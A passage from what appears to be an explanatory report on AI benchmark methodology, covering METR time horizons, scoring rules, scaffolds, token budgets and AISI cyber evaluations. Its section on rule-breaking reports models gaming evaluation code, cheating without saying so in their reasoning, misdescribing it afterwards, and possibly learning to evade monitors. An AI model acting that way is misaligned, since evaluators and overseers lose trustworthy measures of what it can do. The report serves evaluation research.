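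In the same analysis, Epoch AI cited its projection that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 52.4% on version 1. Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on version 2, less than three weeks before the deadline. The projection therefore came true only because Epoch AI corrected the errors in the benchmark.

### Runs that fail for technical reasons

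Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run that breaks down before the model can answer. Epoch AI has handled such runs in several ways. When it tested Gemini 3 Pro, for example, Google's service repeatedly returned errors, so Epoch AI retried each affected problem at least ten times before marking it wrong. It marked three of the 48 Tier 4 problems wrong for this reason. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had finished and solved all three.

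xAI's Grok 4 had errors on eight Tier 4 problems, most of which Epoch AI counted as wrong. It scored 2% and could have scored at most 19%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI instead drew 100 problems at random from Tiers 1–3 and retried them until every one finished, which made the standard error larger. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has also accepted runs in which up to 2% of problems fail.

Leaving out runs that failed because of errors can bias a score unless the errors are random. Errors may be more common on hard problems, because a model that works longer makes more requests, any of which can fail. Leaving out runs in which the model broke the rules is a similar but more serious problem, because the model's own behaviour determines which results are missing.

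### Two very different scores for the same runs

METR normally counts a run as a failure if reviewers find that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task forbids. In 2026, this rule greatly affected the scores of two OpenAI models.

METR added GPT-5.4 to its time horizons page on 10 April. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reported a horizon of about 5.7 hours under the standard rule and about 13 hours if the rule-breaking runs counted as successes. The article is a secondary, AI-generated report, and it wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own.

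Smith also compared both GPT-5.4 figures with Claude Opus 4.6's figure of about 12 hours. GPT-5.4 is well behind under the strict rule and slightly ahead under the lenient one. But the Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from the strict rule, and counting that model's flagged runs as successes could raise it too, so the lenient comparison is fair only if METR scores both models that way.

The gap was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) gave three results from the same runs:

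| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model's horizon under the strict rule was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. Under the lenient rule, it would have been far longer than either.

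METR published these alternative scores alongside its standard result and did not change its rule, so they are not technically revisions, but they show how much a change of rule could move a score. At METR's January doubling time of 131 days, the difference between the strict and lenient scores equals about five months of progress for GPT-5.4 and about 20 months for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but the judgement can't also serve as evidence that the trend is continuing, because it relies on that trend. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR said the review did not change any of its conclusions.

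### What each scoring rule assumes

The three rules differ in their assumptions about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task, with s honest successes and c rule-breaking runs. Let q be the share of those rule-breaking runs in which it would have succeeded honestly. Its honest success rate is then

(s + qc) / n.

Counting the runs as failures sets q to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Discarding them assumes the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others.

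Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 12-hour task. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and breaks the rules three times. Its success rate is 33% if the evaluator counts the three rule-breaking runs as failures, 67% if it discards them, and 83% if it counts them as successes. If this were the only long task and the slope of METR's curve were 1, the corresponding horizons would be 6, 24 and 60 hours.

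The strict rule is the best choice if models mainly break the rules when they are stuck. It also fits the score's purpose of measuring whether a model can do the work. A company that asks for a working program doesn't benefit from one that only passes the tests. But the strict rule can underestimate ability, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. That matters when governments or developers use the score to judge whether a model is dangerous.

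The strict score depends on how often a model cheats as well as on its ability. METR believes that the wording of tasks and of the scaffold's prompts can influence the rate of cheating. Clearer instructions could therefore raise a model's horizon by reducing cheating, even if the model became no better at programming.

Counting the runs as successes gives an upper limit on what the model might have achieved within the rules. It is also somewhat defensible when the rules are unclear, because the model may have taken a route that appeared to be allowed. In security work, finding an unexpected way into a system can even be part of the skill being tested. But AISI is right to set a scope for its hacking tasks, because attacking the test software shows little about whether a model can break into the intended target.

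The lenient rule is especially unsuitable for calculating time horizons. METR fits its curve on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A shortcut may be no harder on a 20-hour task than on a one-hour task, so counting it as a success flattens the curve and pushes the 50% point far beyond the tasks in the suite. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a horizon of over 270 hours is almost entirely extrapolation.

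Discarding the runs is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. If models cheat mostly on attempts that are going badly, the remaining runs make them look too capable. Discarding runs also removes data where METR has the least. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no results on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

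An evaluator can learn more about q by closing the loophole and running the task again. If the model then succeeds legitimately, its score under the strict rule was too low. Closing the loophole also changes the test, so the evaluator needs to rerun older models too.

### How often models break the rules, and what reviewers can miss

Rule-breaking is common enough that evaluators should expect it from any model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines it in cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set limits. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, with no clear tendency for more capable models to do so more often.

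AISI used a language model to search each run's records for prohibited actions. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower limits.

These rates include failed attempts to cheat. If a model tried to cheat in 10% of its runs, changing the scoring rule could move its overall pass rate by at most 10 percentage points, apart from cases the monitor missed. The change would be smaller if some attempts failed. But a modest change in the pass rate can still greatly change a time horizon if it falls mainly on the longest tasks.

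AISI has people review run records for its published capability results to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. To its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without AISI noticing. It can't be certain, because when it asked models about their behaviour, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so reviewers have to examine their actions too.

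Faulty tasks can make rule-breaking worse. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get around the error that it set off a security alert. Counting this run as an ordinary failure would penalise the model for the evaluator's mistake. If the attempt had succeeded, counting it as a success would have been no better. The evaluator should drop such a task, or repair it and rerun it.

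Changes in how well evaluators detect cheating can also distort comparisons over time. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct fairly overt and warned that later models may learn to avoid detection. If reviewers caught fewer of a newer model's rule-breaking runs, its strict score would move closer to its lenient one, and it would appear more capable than an older model whose cheating they had caught. If evaluators applied better detection only to new models, those models would appear less capable by comparison. Evaluators can avoid this second problem by running the improved monitor on stored records of old runs and regrading them.

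## Changing the agent software and the compute budget

Evaluators need to re-run models after changing the scaffold or increasing the token budget, which they don't need to do after correcting an answer key. The effect of these changes varies too much between models for a single correction factor to replace the re-run.

### How software and budgets affect a model's work

At each step, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the output of earlier commands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, token use therefore grows quadratically with the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens.

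Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is then enough for about 50 steps. After 100 steps, the model has used about 10 million tokens and its history has reached 200,000 tokens, the most that some models can read at once. The run would have to end there, even if budget remained. Some scaffolds avoid this limit through compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier steps with a summary. If this happens whenever the history reaches 130,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million is enough for roughly 750 steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used this threshold when they tested models at AISI with very large budgets.

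Changing a model's tools can also change its score, and the effect is larger for some models than others. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compares three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same programming tasks. With Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, the largest model scored 50.5%, mini 38.3% and nano 37.4%. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, they scored 54.7%, 50.7% and 52.1%. The largest model's lead over nano shrank from 13 points to under three, and nano overtook mini. The smaller models may rely more on the tools OpenAI designed for them.

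The choice of scaffold can also change which company appears to be ahead. When CAIS tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Terminus-2, Claude led by 56.7% to 50.5%. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%.

A better scaffold can partly make up for a smaller budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how researchers spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure of an agent for cybersecurity tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that the original agent needed. Changing the scaffold therefore changes the test conditions even if the token budget stays the same.

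Larger budgets also help some model families more than others. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raised the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 and then 50. Claude models gained most, while GPT models tended to level off earlier. Raising such a limit could therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

### METR's test of its old and new software

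When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on its original tasks in both programs. The table shows their 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR then compared each model's success rates task by task, using a paired t-test. This controls for task difficulty, so it can detect smaller effects than a comparison of two horizons. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR concluded that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but didn't know why Vivaria's scaffold worked better for them.

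Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, although its success rates did not differ significantly between the two programs. A few differing results on long tasks could account for the increase. METR also looked for tasks that one program made easier, but only three showed a significant difference. METR found no systematic pattern among the outliers.

METR repeated the test with three models on its new task suite and found very little difference. GPT-4o's horizon went from 6 minutes in Vivaria to 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. The same switch had lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks. Either the effect of the software depends on the tasks as well as the model, or much of the earlier difference was chance.

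METR thinks the software explains little of its January revision. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon barely changed, and o3, whose horizon rose because of the new tasks, are consistent with this view. GPT-4o is harder to classify, because changing only the software lowered its horizon about as much as changing only the tasks did.

The software may also have affected the trend more than METR's conclusion suggests, because GPT-4o is the oldest of the five models. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of their horizons on the old tasks gives a doubling time of about 122 days with Vivaria and 105 with Inspect. Nearly all of this 14% fall comes from GPT-4o. But five models are too few for a firm estimate, and the gap between the two programs was smaller on the new tasks, which METR now uses.

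### Epoch AI's rebuilt coding test

METR published its bridge test, so readers can check its conclusion. Epoch AI made a larger change to its software two weeks later, but its changelog contains no comparable figures.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and the evaluator runs tests to see whether the problem is fixed. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its own setup for the benchmark, with what it called a "major upgrade of scaffolding, environments, and token limits".

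The new scaffold gives models a command line and two kinds of editing tool, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. The prompt includes the token budget, and the scaffold shows the model how many tokens are left after each turn. The prompt also includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function throughout the project, including in the tests, and then fail because Epoch AI grades its work with the original tests.

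Epoch AI allows up to two million tokens of new text per problem, plus 20 million tokens of history that the model rereads from a cache. It has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop. The test environment has no internet access and contains no record of later changes to the project, so models can't look up the human solution.

Epoch AI re-evaluated a set of "key models" and reported that performance improved significantly. The changelog doesn't list those models or give their scores before and after the change. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a secondary source, gives version 2 scores of 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2, but no version 1 scores.

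The blog compares GPT-5.1's 68% with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported and attributes the eight-point gap to the scaffold. But the two testers used different setups, so the gap can't show how much Epoch AI's rebuild raised scores. It could also reflect settings other than the scaffold. The choice of problems probably explains little of it, since Epoch AI leaves out only 16 of the 500, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

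Epoch AI's default chart shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. This prevents readers from mistaking better software for a better model, but it also leaves out any older model that Epoch AI did not re-run. Results from later minor versions appear on the same chart because Epoch AI does not expect those versions to affect existing scores.

However, other studies may still use old results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), published a month after the rebuild, maintainers of three of the projects reviewed code written by five models. METR took the code from Epoch AI runs that it dated to 2025, so apparently from the old setup. With better tools, the same models might have written code that the maintainers liked more.

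SWE-bench's maintainers follow a more conservative policy on their own leaderboard for simple agents. They make general fixes to the scaffold and record them with version numbers, but they do not tune it for higher scores. This makes results easier to compare over time, but it can leave measured performance far below what is achievable. In late 2024, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal one.

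That gap has since narrowed, and the best models now have little room to improve. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 scoring 97% with a simple scaffold on 1 September 2026, so better software could add at most three points to its score. Differences in software now mainly affect the scores of older models.

### FrontierMath's tenfold token increase

On 13 November 2025, three months before the SWE-bench rebuild, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath limit from 100,000 tokens per problem to one million because models were exceeding the old limit more and more often. It re-ran only "a selection of recent, high-performing models", so the benchmark's results include scores obtained under both limits.

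Re-running only strong models does less harm after increasing the budget than after correcting a faulty problem. A larger budget mostly helps models that were running out of tokens, and weaker models may give up or submit a wrong answer well before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this when they tested six models on FrontierMath's 12 public problems. The two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving.

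Epoch AI could check this from its stored records by counting how often each old model hit the limit. A model that never hit it would probably score about the same with a larger budget, though it might pace its work differently because the prompt states the limit.

Even the new limit was probably too low for some models. In the same tests, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The gain varied widely between models, some of which may have seen the public problems in training.

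A re-run can change more than the budget. In its first test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI marked 21 of the 290 problems wrong because Google's service kept returning errors. The model scored 10%, but could have scored up to 17% without those errors. The re-run with the larger budget had no such errors, so any increase in the score could have come from the larger budget or from the absence of errors.

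### AISI's cyber horizons: from eight months to 4.7

AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity using METR's general approach. Its December 2025 trends report gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on their doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, dates that estimate to November 2025 and adds an internal estimate of 4.7 months, made in February 2026.

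AISI described the difference between its two estimates as an acceleration, but several things had changed between them. It has not said how much of the difference came from new models and how much from its method.

The trends report defined the horizon at a 50% success rate and the February estimate used 80%, but this doesn't explain the change in doubling time, because AISI says its November estimate was eight months at either level. AISI also changed how it set the human times. The trends report relied on experts' estimates for the cyber tasks, while according to the May post, AISI had timed people on over a third of them. The effect on the doubling time is unknown.

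New models could account for part of the change, because AISI's cyber tests included five released between November 2025 and February 2026, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.3 Codex. But no single model made much difference, since leaving any one out of the February fit gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, still far below eight.

The period covered is probably the most important difference. The trends report described progress from early 2023 to mid-2025, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months for cyber tasks since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Changing only the period shortened Lyptus's estimate by 42%, close to the 41% fall in AISI's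 estimate.

AISI's older data points may also have made early progress look too slow. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later and possibly better checkpoint but plotted the score at the original release date. This would raise the early part of the trend line and lengthen the doubling time. A line that starts in late 2024 largely avoids the problem.

Much of the apparent acceleration between November and February had therefore probably happened earlier. AI progress in cybersecurity seems to have sped up after late 2024, but the November estimate averaged the faster period with slower years. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks over a similar period, which makes the faster rate more credible. To separate the causes, AISI would need to fit the November models over the February period and then add the new models.

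### The effect of 50 million tokens

Both estimates came before AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. That paper compared horizons at the limit used in AISI's February estimate, 2.5 million tokens per task, with horizons at 50 million.

An evaluator can make this comparison without running each model twice. McFadyen and colleagues record the number of tokens a model has used when it first solves a task, and calculate the success rate at budget t as

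S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t).

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever succeeds and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it succeeded. The last term is 1 if the run succeeded within the budget and 0 if it succeeded later. If four of ten runs succeed, after 1, 2, 6 and 30 million tokens, the success rate is 20% at 2.5 million tokens and 40% at 50 million.

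AISI fitted its horizons to success rates cut off in this way. The results for both budgets come from the same runs, so random differences between runs don't affect the comparison. The method may still underestimate how well a model would do with a real limit of 2.5 million tokens, since a model that knew it had little time might work faster.

At the current frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The table compares these results with the earlier estimates. The July figures come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

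| AISI's estimate | Period | Tokens per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | Not stated | About 243 days |
| February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 2.5 million | About 143 days |
| July 2026 | Past year | 2.5 million | 67 to 91 days |
| July 2026 | Past year | 50 million | 40 to 50 days |

The two July rows separate the effect of the budget from the other causes. At 2.5 million tokens, horizons were doubling about 1.8 times as fast as in the February estimate. This increase reflects stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, and the shorter period. The larger budget multiplied the growth rate by a further 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the budget accounts for a little under half of the total change since February.

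The budget affects the trend because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would take. It roughly estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate new models from old ones. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

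The relationship between task length and token use is uncertain. AISI reports that the number of tokens needed rises with human completion time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a budget 20 times as large would cover tasks at least 20 times as long. Its rough cost figures imply that the same increase would cover tasks only about six times as long. The frontier horizon grew sevenfold. Newer models may also need far fewer tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest cyber tasks, all of eight hours or more, within 2.5 million tokens.

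The 14-hour estimate may also be an extrapolation. In May, AISI's longest task in this suite took 12 hours, and AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. It produced the July estimates with a penalised curve, which avoids extreme results when a model passes almost everything. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, the 14-hour estimate depends on the shape of the curve and the strength of the penalty, as does part of the 60% increase in the trend.

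Lyptus found a similar effect when it re-ran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with two million tokens, raising the limit to 10 million. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. But re-running only the failures can raise the score by chance alone, since the model gets another try at tasks it was unlucky to fail and keeps credit for any lucky passes.

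A test of AI codebreaking shows how large this bias can be. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 two hours per task and then re-ran every task with 16 hours. In one part of the benchmark, with the longer limit, the model solved 57 tasks it had failed before and failed 12 it had solved, a net gain of 45. If the researchers had re-run only the failures, they would have reported a gain of 57.

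### Fixed budgets and capability curves

In May, AISI acknowledged that its 2.5-million-token limit understated what models could do. It kept the limit to make results comparable over time and to stop the best models from passing nearly every task. By July, it argued that evaluators should publish capability curves, which show how a model's score changes as its budget grows.

A fixed budget used to be reasonable because most models stopped improving after a modest number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that this had changed for frontier models since November 2025. In tests with the security company Irregular, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The same limit therefore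 lowers new models' scores more than old ones', which makes progress look slower than it is.

Evaluators can still use a low token limit to measure what a model can do cheaply, which matters when they want to know what a criminal with little money could achieve. A well-funded attacker could spend much more, and a score at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence about that risk. A fixed number of tokens is also an imperfect measure of cost, since prices per token differ between models and fall over time.

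Curves are less informative for some kinds of work. AISI's July post reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. But McFadyen and colleagues found that public tests already use up to 7.3 million tokens on one of these benchmarks and 16 million on the other. Raising these limits to 10 million and 30 million added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

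Other researchers disagree about whether long runs keep helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that their performance plateaued. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although each increase eventually helped less. The software may explain the difference. The first study left out methods that compress a model's history, while AISI relied on these methods to keep long runs going.

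AISI's curves can reflect extra guesses as well as extra work. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 percentage points when the software gave models feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a researcher working on an open question doesn't get it.

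Large token budgets are less of a financial obstacle than their size suggests. In AISI's March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 cyber tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model. Staff would also have to review much longer records. Longer runs give models more opportunities to cheat, and AISI's cheating review found that models often do so.

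Evaluators who keep full records can use both approaches. A single set of long runs gives a score at every smaller budget, so AISI could continue its 2.5-million-token series and publish the curves beside it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models across a wide range of matched budgets. Older models would need new long runs, since no one can extend a run that stopped at 2.5 million tokens.

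AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test, the point at which more tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks. This works only if the test includes tasks that are still too hard for the model. By December 2026, AISI was using more difficult simulated networks to compare the strongest models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

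## Refitting the statistics without running any model again

METR's refit of 3 March 2026 corrected a mistake in the formula behind its curves and lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR announced the correction in one line of its update log. Later that month it published a fuller explanation, along with a test of how much other reasonable formulas would change the scores.

### The penalty that flattened METR's curves

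METR's curve for each model has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. METR meant to choose the values that make the recorded results most probable, which means maximising

L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)].

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of runs the model passed on a task, p is the pass rate the curve predicts, and w is the weight METR gives the task. Until March, however, METR was maximising

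C × L − β², where C = 10.

The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, a technique called regularisation, to stop a formula from fitting random noise. This one pulled every slope towards zero, where a curve predicts a 50% pass rate on every task, whether it takes a person three seconds or 20 hours. No model behaves like that, so the penalty only made the curves too shallow. The constant C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty. METR raised it from 10 to 100,000, so the penalty is still in the code but is too weak to matter.

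A shallower curve raises some horizons and lowers others. The penalty applied only to the slope, so h was free to vary, and the best value of h always makes the weighted average of the predicted pass rates equal that of the recorded ones. If a flatter curve predicts fewer passes on short tasks, it has to predict more on long ones. In effect, the curve pivots around a point among the tasks with the most uncertain outcomes.

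A strong model has few tasks beyond its 50% horizon, so its pivot is at a task length where it passes more than half the time. Flattening the curve around that pivot moves the 50% point to longer tasks, which raises the horizon. A weak model fails most of the suite, and its pivot is at a length where it usually fails. A flatter curve then reaches 50% at shorter tasks than before, so the horizon falls.

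If t₀ is the task length at the pivot and o is the model's odds of success there, then

h = t₀ × o^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is t₀ × (o/4)^(1/β), so flattening the curve lowers the horizon whenever the odds at the pivot are below 4 to 1. The table applies both formulas to two invented models.

| Invented model | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: odds of 2 to 1 on three-hour tasks | 0.6 | 9.5 hours | 57 minutes |
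| Same model, flatter curve | 0.5 | 12 hours | 45 minutes |
| Weak: odds of 1 to 2 on 12-minute tasks | 0.6 | 3.8 minutes | 23 seconds |
| Same model, flatter curve | 0.5 | 3 minutes | 11 seconds |

METR found the same pattern in its real data. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Its effect on 80% horizons was larger for earlier models, as in the example, where the weak model's 80% horizon halves.

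### Claude Opus 4.6 before and after

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model on METR's page at the time. In February, METR estimated that horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from six to nearly 98 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. Removing the penalty reduced the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes and the upper end of the interval to 66 hours.

The model's 80% horizon rose instead, from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.53 to 0.59. The old and new curves cross at tasks of roughly 2.6 hours, where both predict a pass rate of about 71%. Because that rate is between 50% and 80%, a steeper curve through the same point brings the two horizons closer together.

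Even the corrected curve is shallow. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, whereas the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about four in METR's original study. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 12 times as long as 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon is less than five times as long. The apparent size of an advance can therefore depend heavily on the slope, though this comparison is rough because the original study used different tasks and predates the correction.

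### How much other choices would change the scores

After finding one mistake, METR checked how sensitive its results were to other choices, starting with the shape of the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. In the formula for L, failing one task with a predicted pass rate of 99.9% counts as much as failing ten tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

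METR demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried curves that are less sensitive to such errors. One never predicts a pass rate above 99.5%, others approach certainty more slowly, and some have no fixed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

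METR tested which curves predict best by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results it had left out. A logistic curve with one common slope for all models was the most accurate. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. So a penalty on the slope can help if it pulls towards the average slope instead of zero. But the test can only compare predictions for tasks in the suite, none of which takes more than 30 hours.

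About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving out the public tasks generally moved 50% time horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50%.

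Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The RE-Bench tasks mostly involve making a program or a model perform better, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well. METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

### Errors in the human times

METR was least certain about the effect of errors in the human times. Researchers' estimates are even rougher than a single person's time, and METR estimates that only 80% of them are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if METR overestimated its length. A strong model that passes such tasks then gets a 50% horizon that is too long.

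METR can't remove these errors from its data, so it added more and measured the effect. It made 200 altered copies of the data at each level of added error and refitted the curve to each copy. On the fitted trend, adding as much error as the data already contained multiplied Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 1.57. If removing the existing error had the opposite effect, the horizon would fall by the same factor, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

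This is a large extrapolation. In individual copies, the effect of the added error ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%, and METR could not rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60%. It also tried the simpler approach of treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

The table collects the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" follow from percentages in METR's analysis.

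| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | 14.5 hours | 1 h 3 min |
| Penalty removed | 12.0 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| Penalty removed, one slope for all models | about 8.4 hours | about 1 h 36 min |
| Penalty removed, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | about 51 min |
| Penalty removed, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours | 1 h 1 min |

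METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the scores within their confidence intervals. Combining the choices, as in the last row of the table, puts Claude Opus 4.6's score at the bottom of its corrected interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. One of METR's other curves gives 5 hours 9 minutes for the same case, which is just below the interval.

METR still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But a different selection of tasks could move a score up or down, whereas most of the alternative analyses lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Given the same tasks, the published figures for the strongest models are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

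Models near the top of the suite are the most sensitive to all these choices. A model in the middle has many tasks on both sides of its 50% horizon, so its pivot is close to 50% and a change of slope barely moves the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had few tasks above its horizon, so there was little data to fit the curve over much of the drop from 71% to 50%. METR's results fit this explanation. Changing the short tasks to passes did not substantially lower any other model's 50% horizon, and errors in the human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

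### An index that refits every model together

METR fits each model's curve separately, so results for a new model can't change an old model's horizon. If METR adopted a common slope, each new model would slightly change that slope and, with it, the other models' horizons. Scores already depend on each other in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 59 benchmarks into a single score for each of 264 models. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results.

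Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

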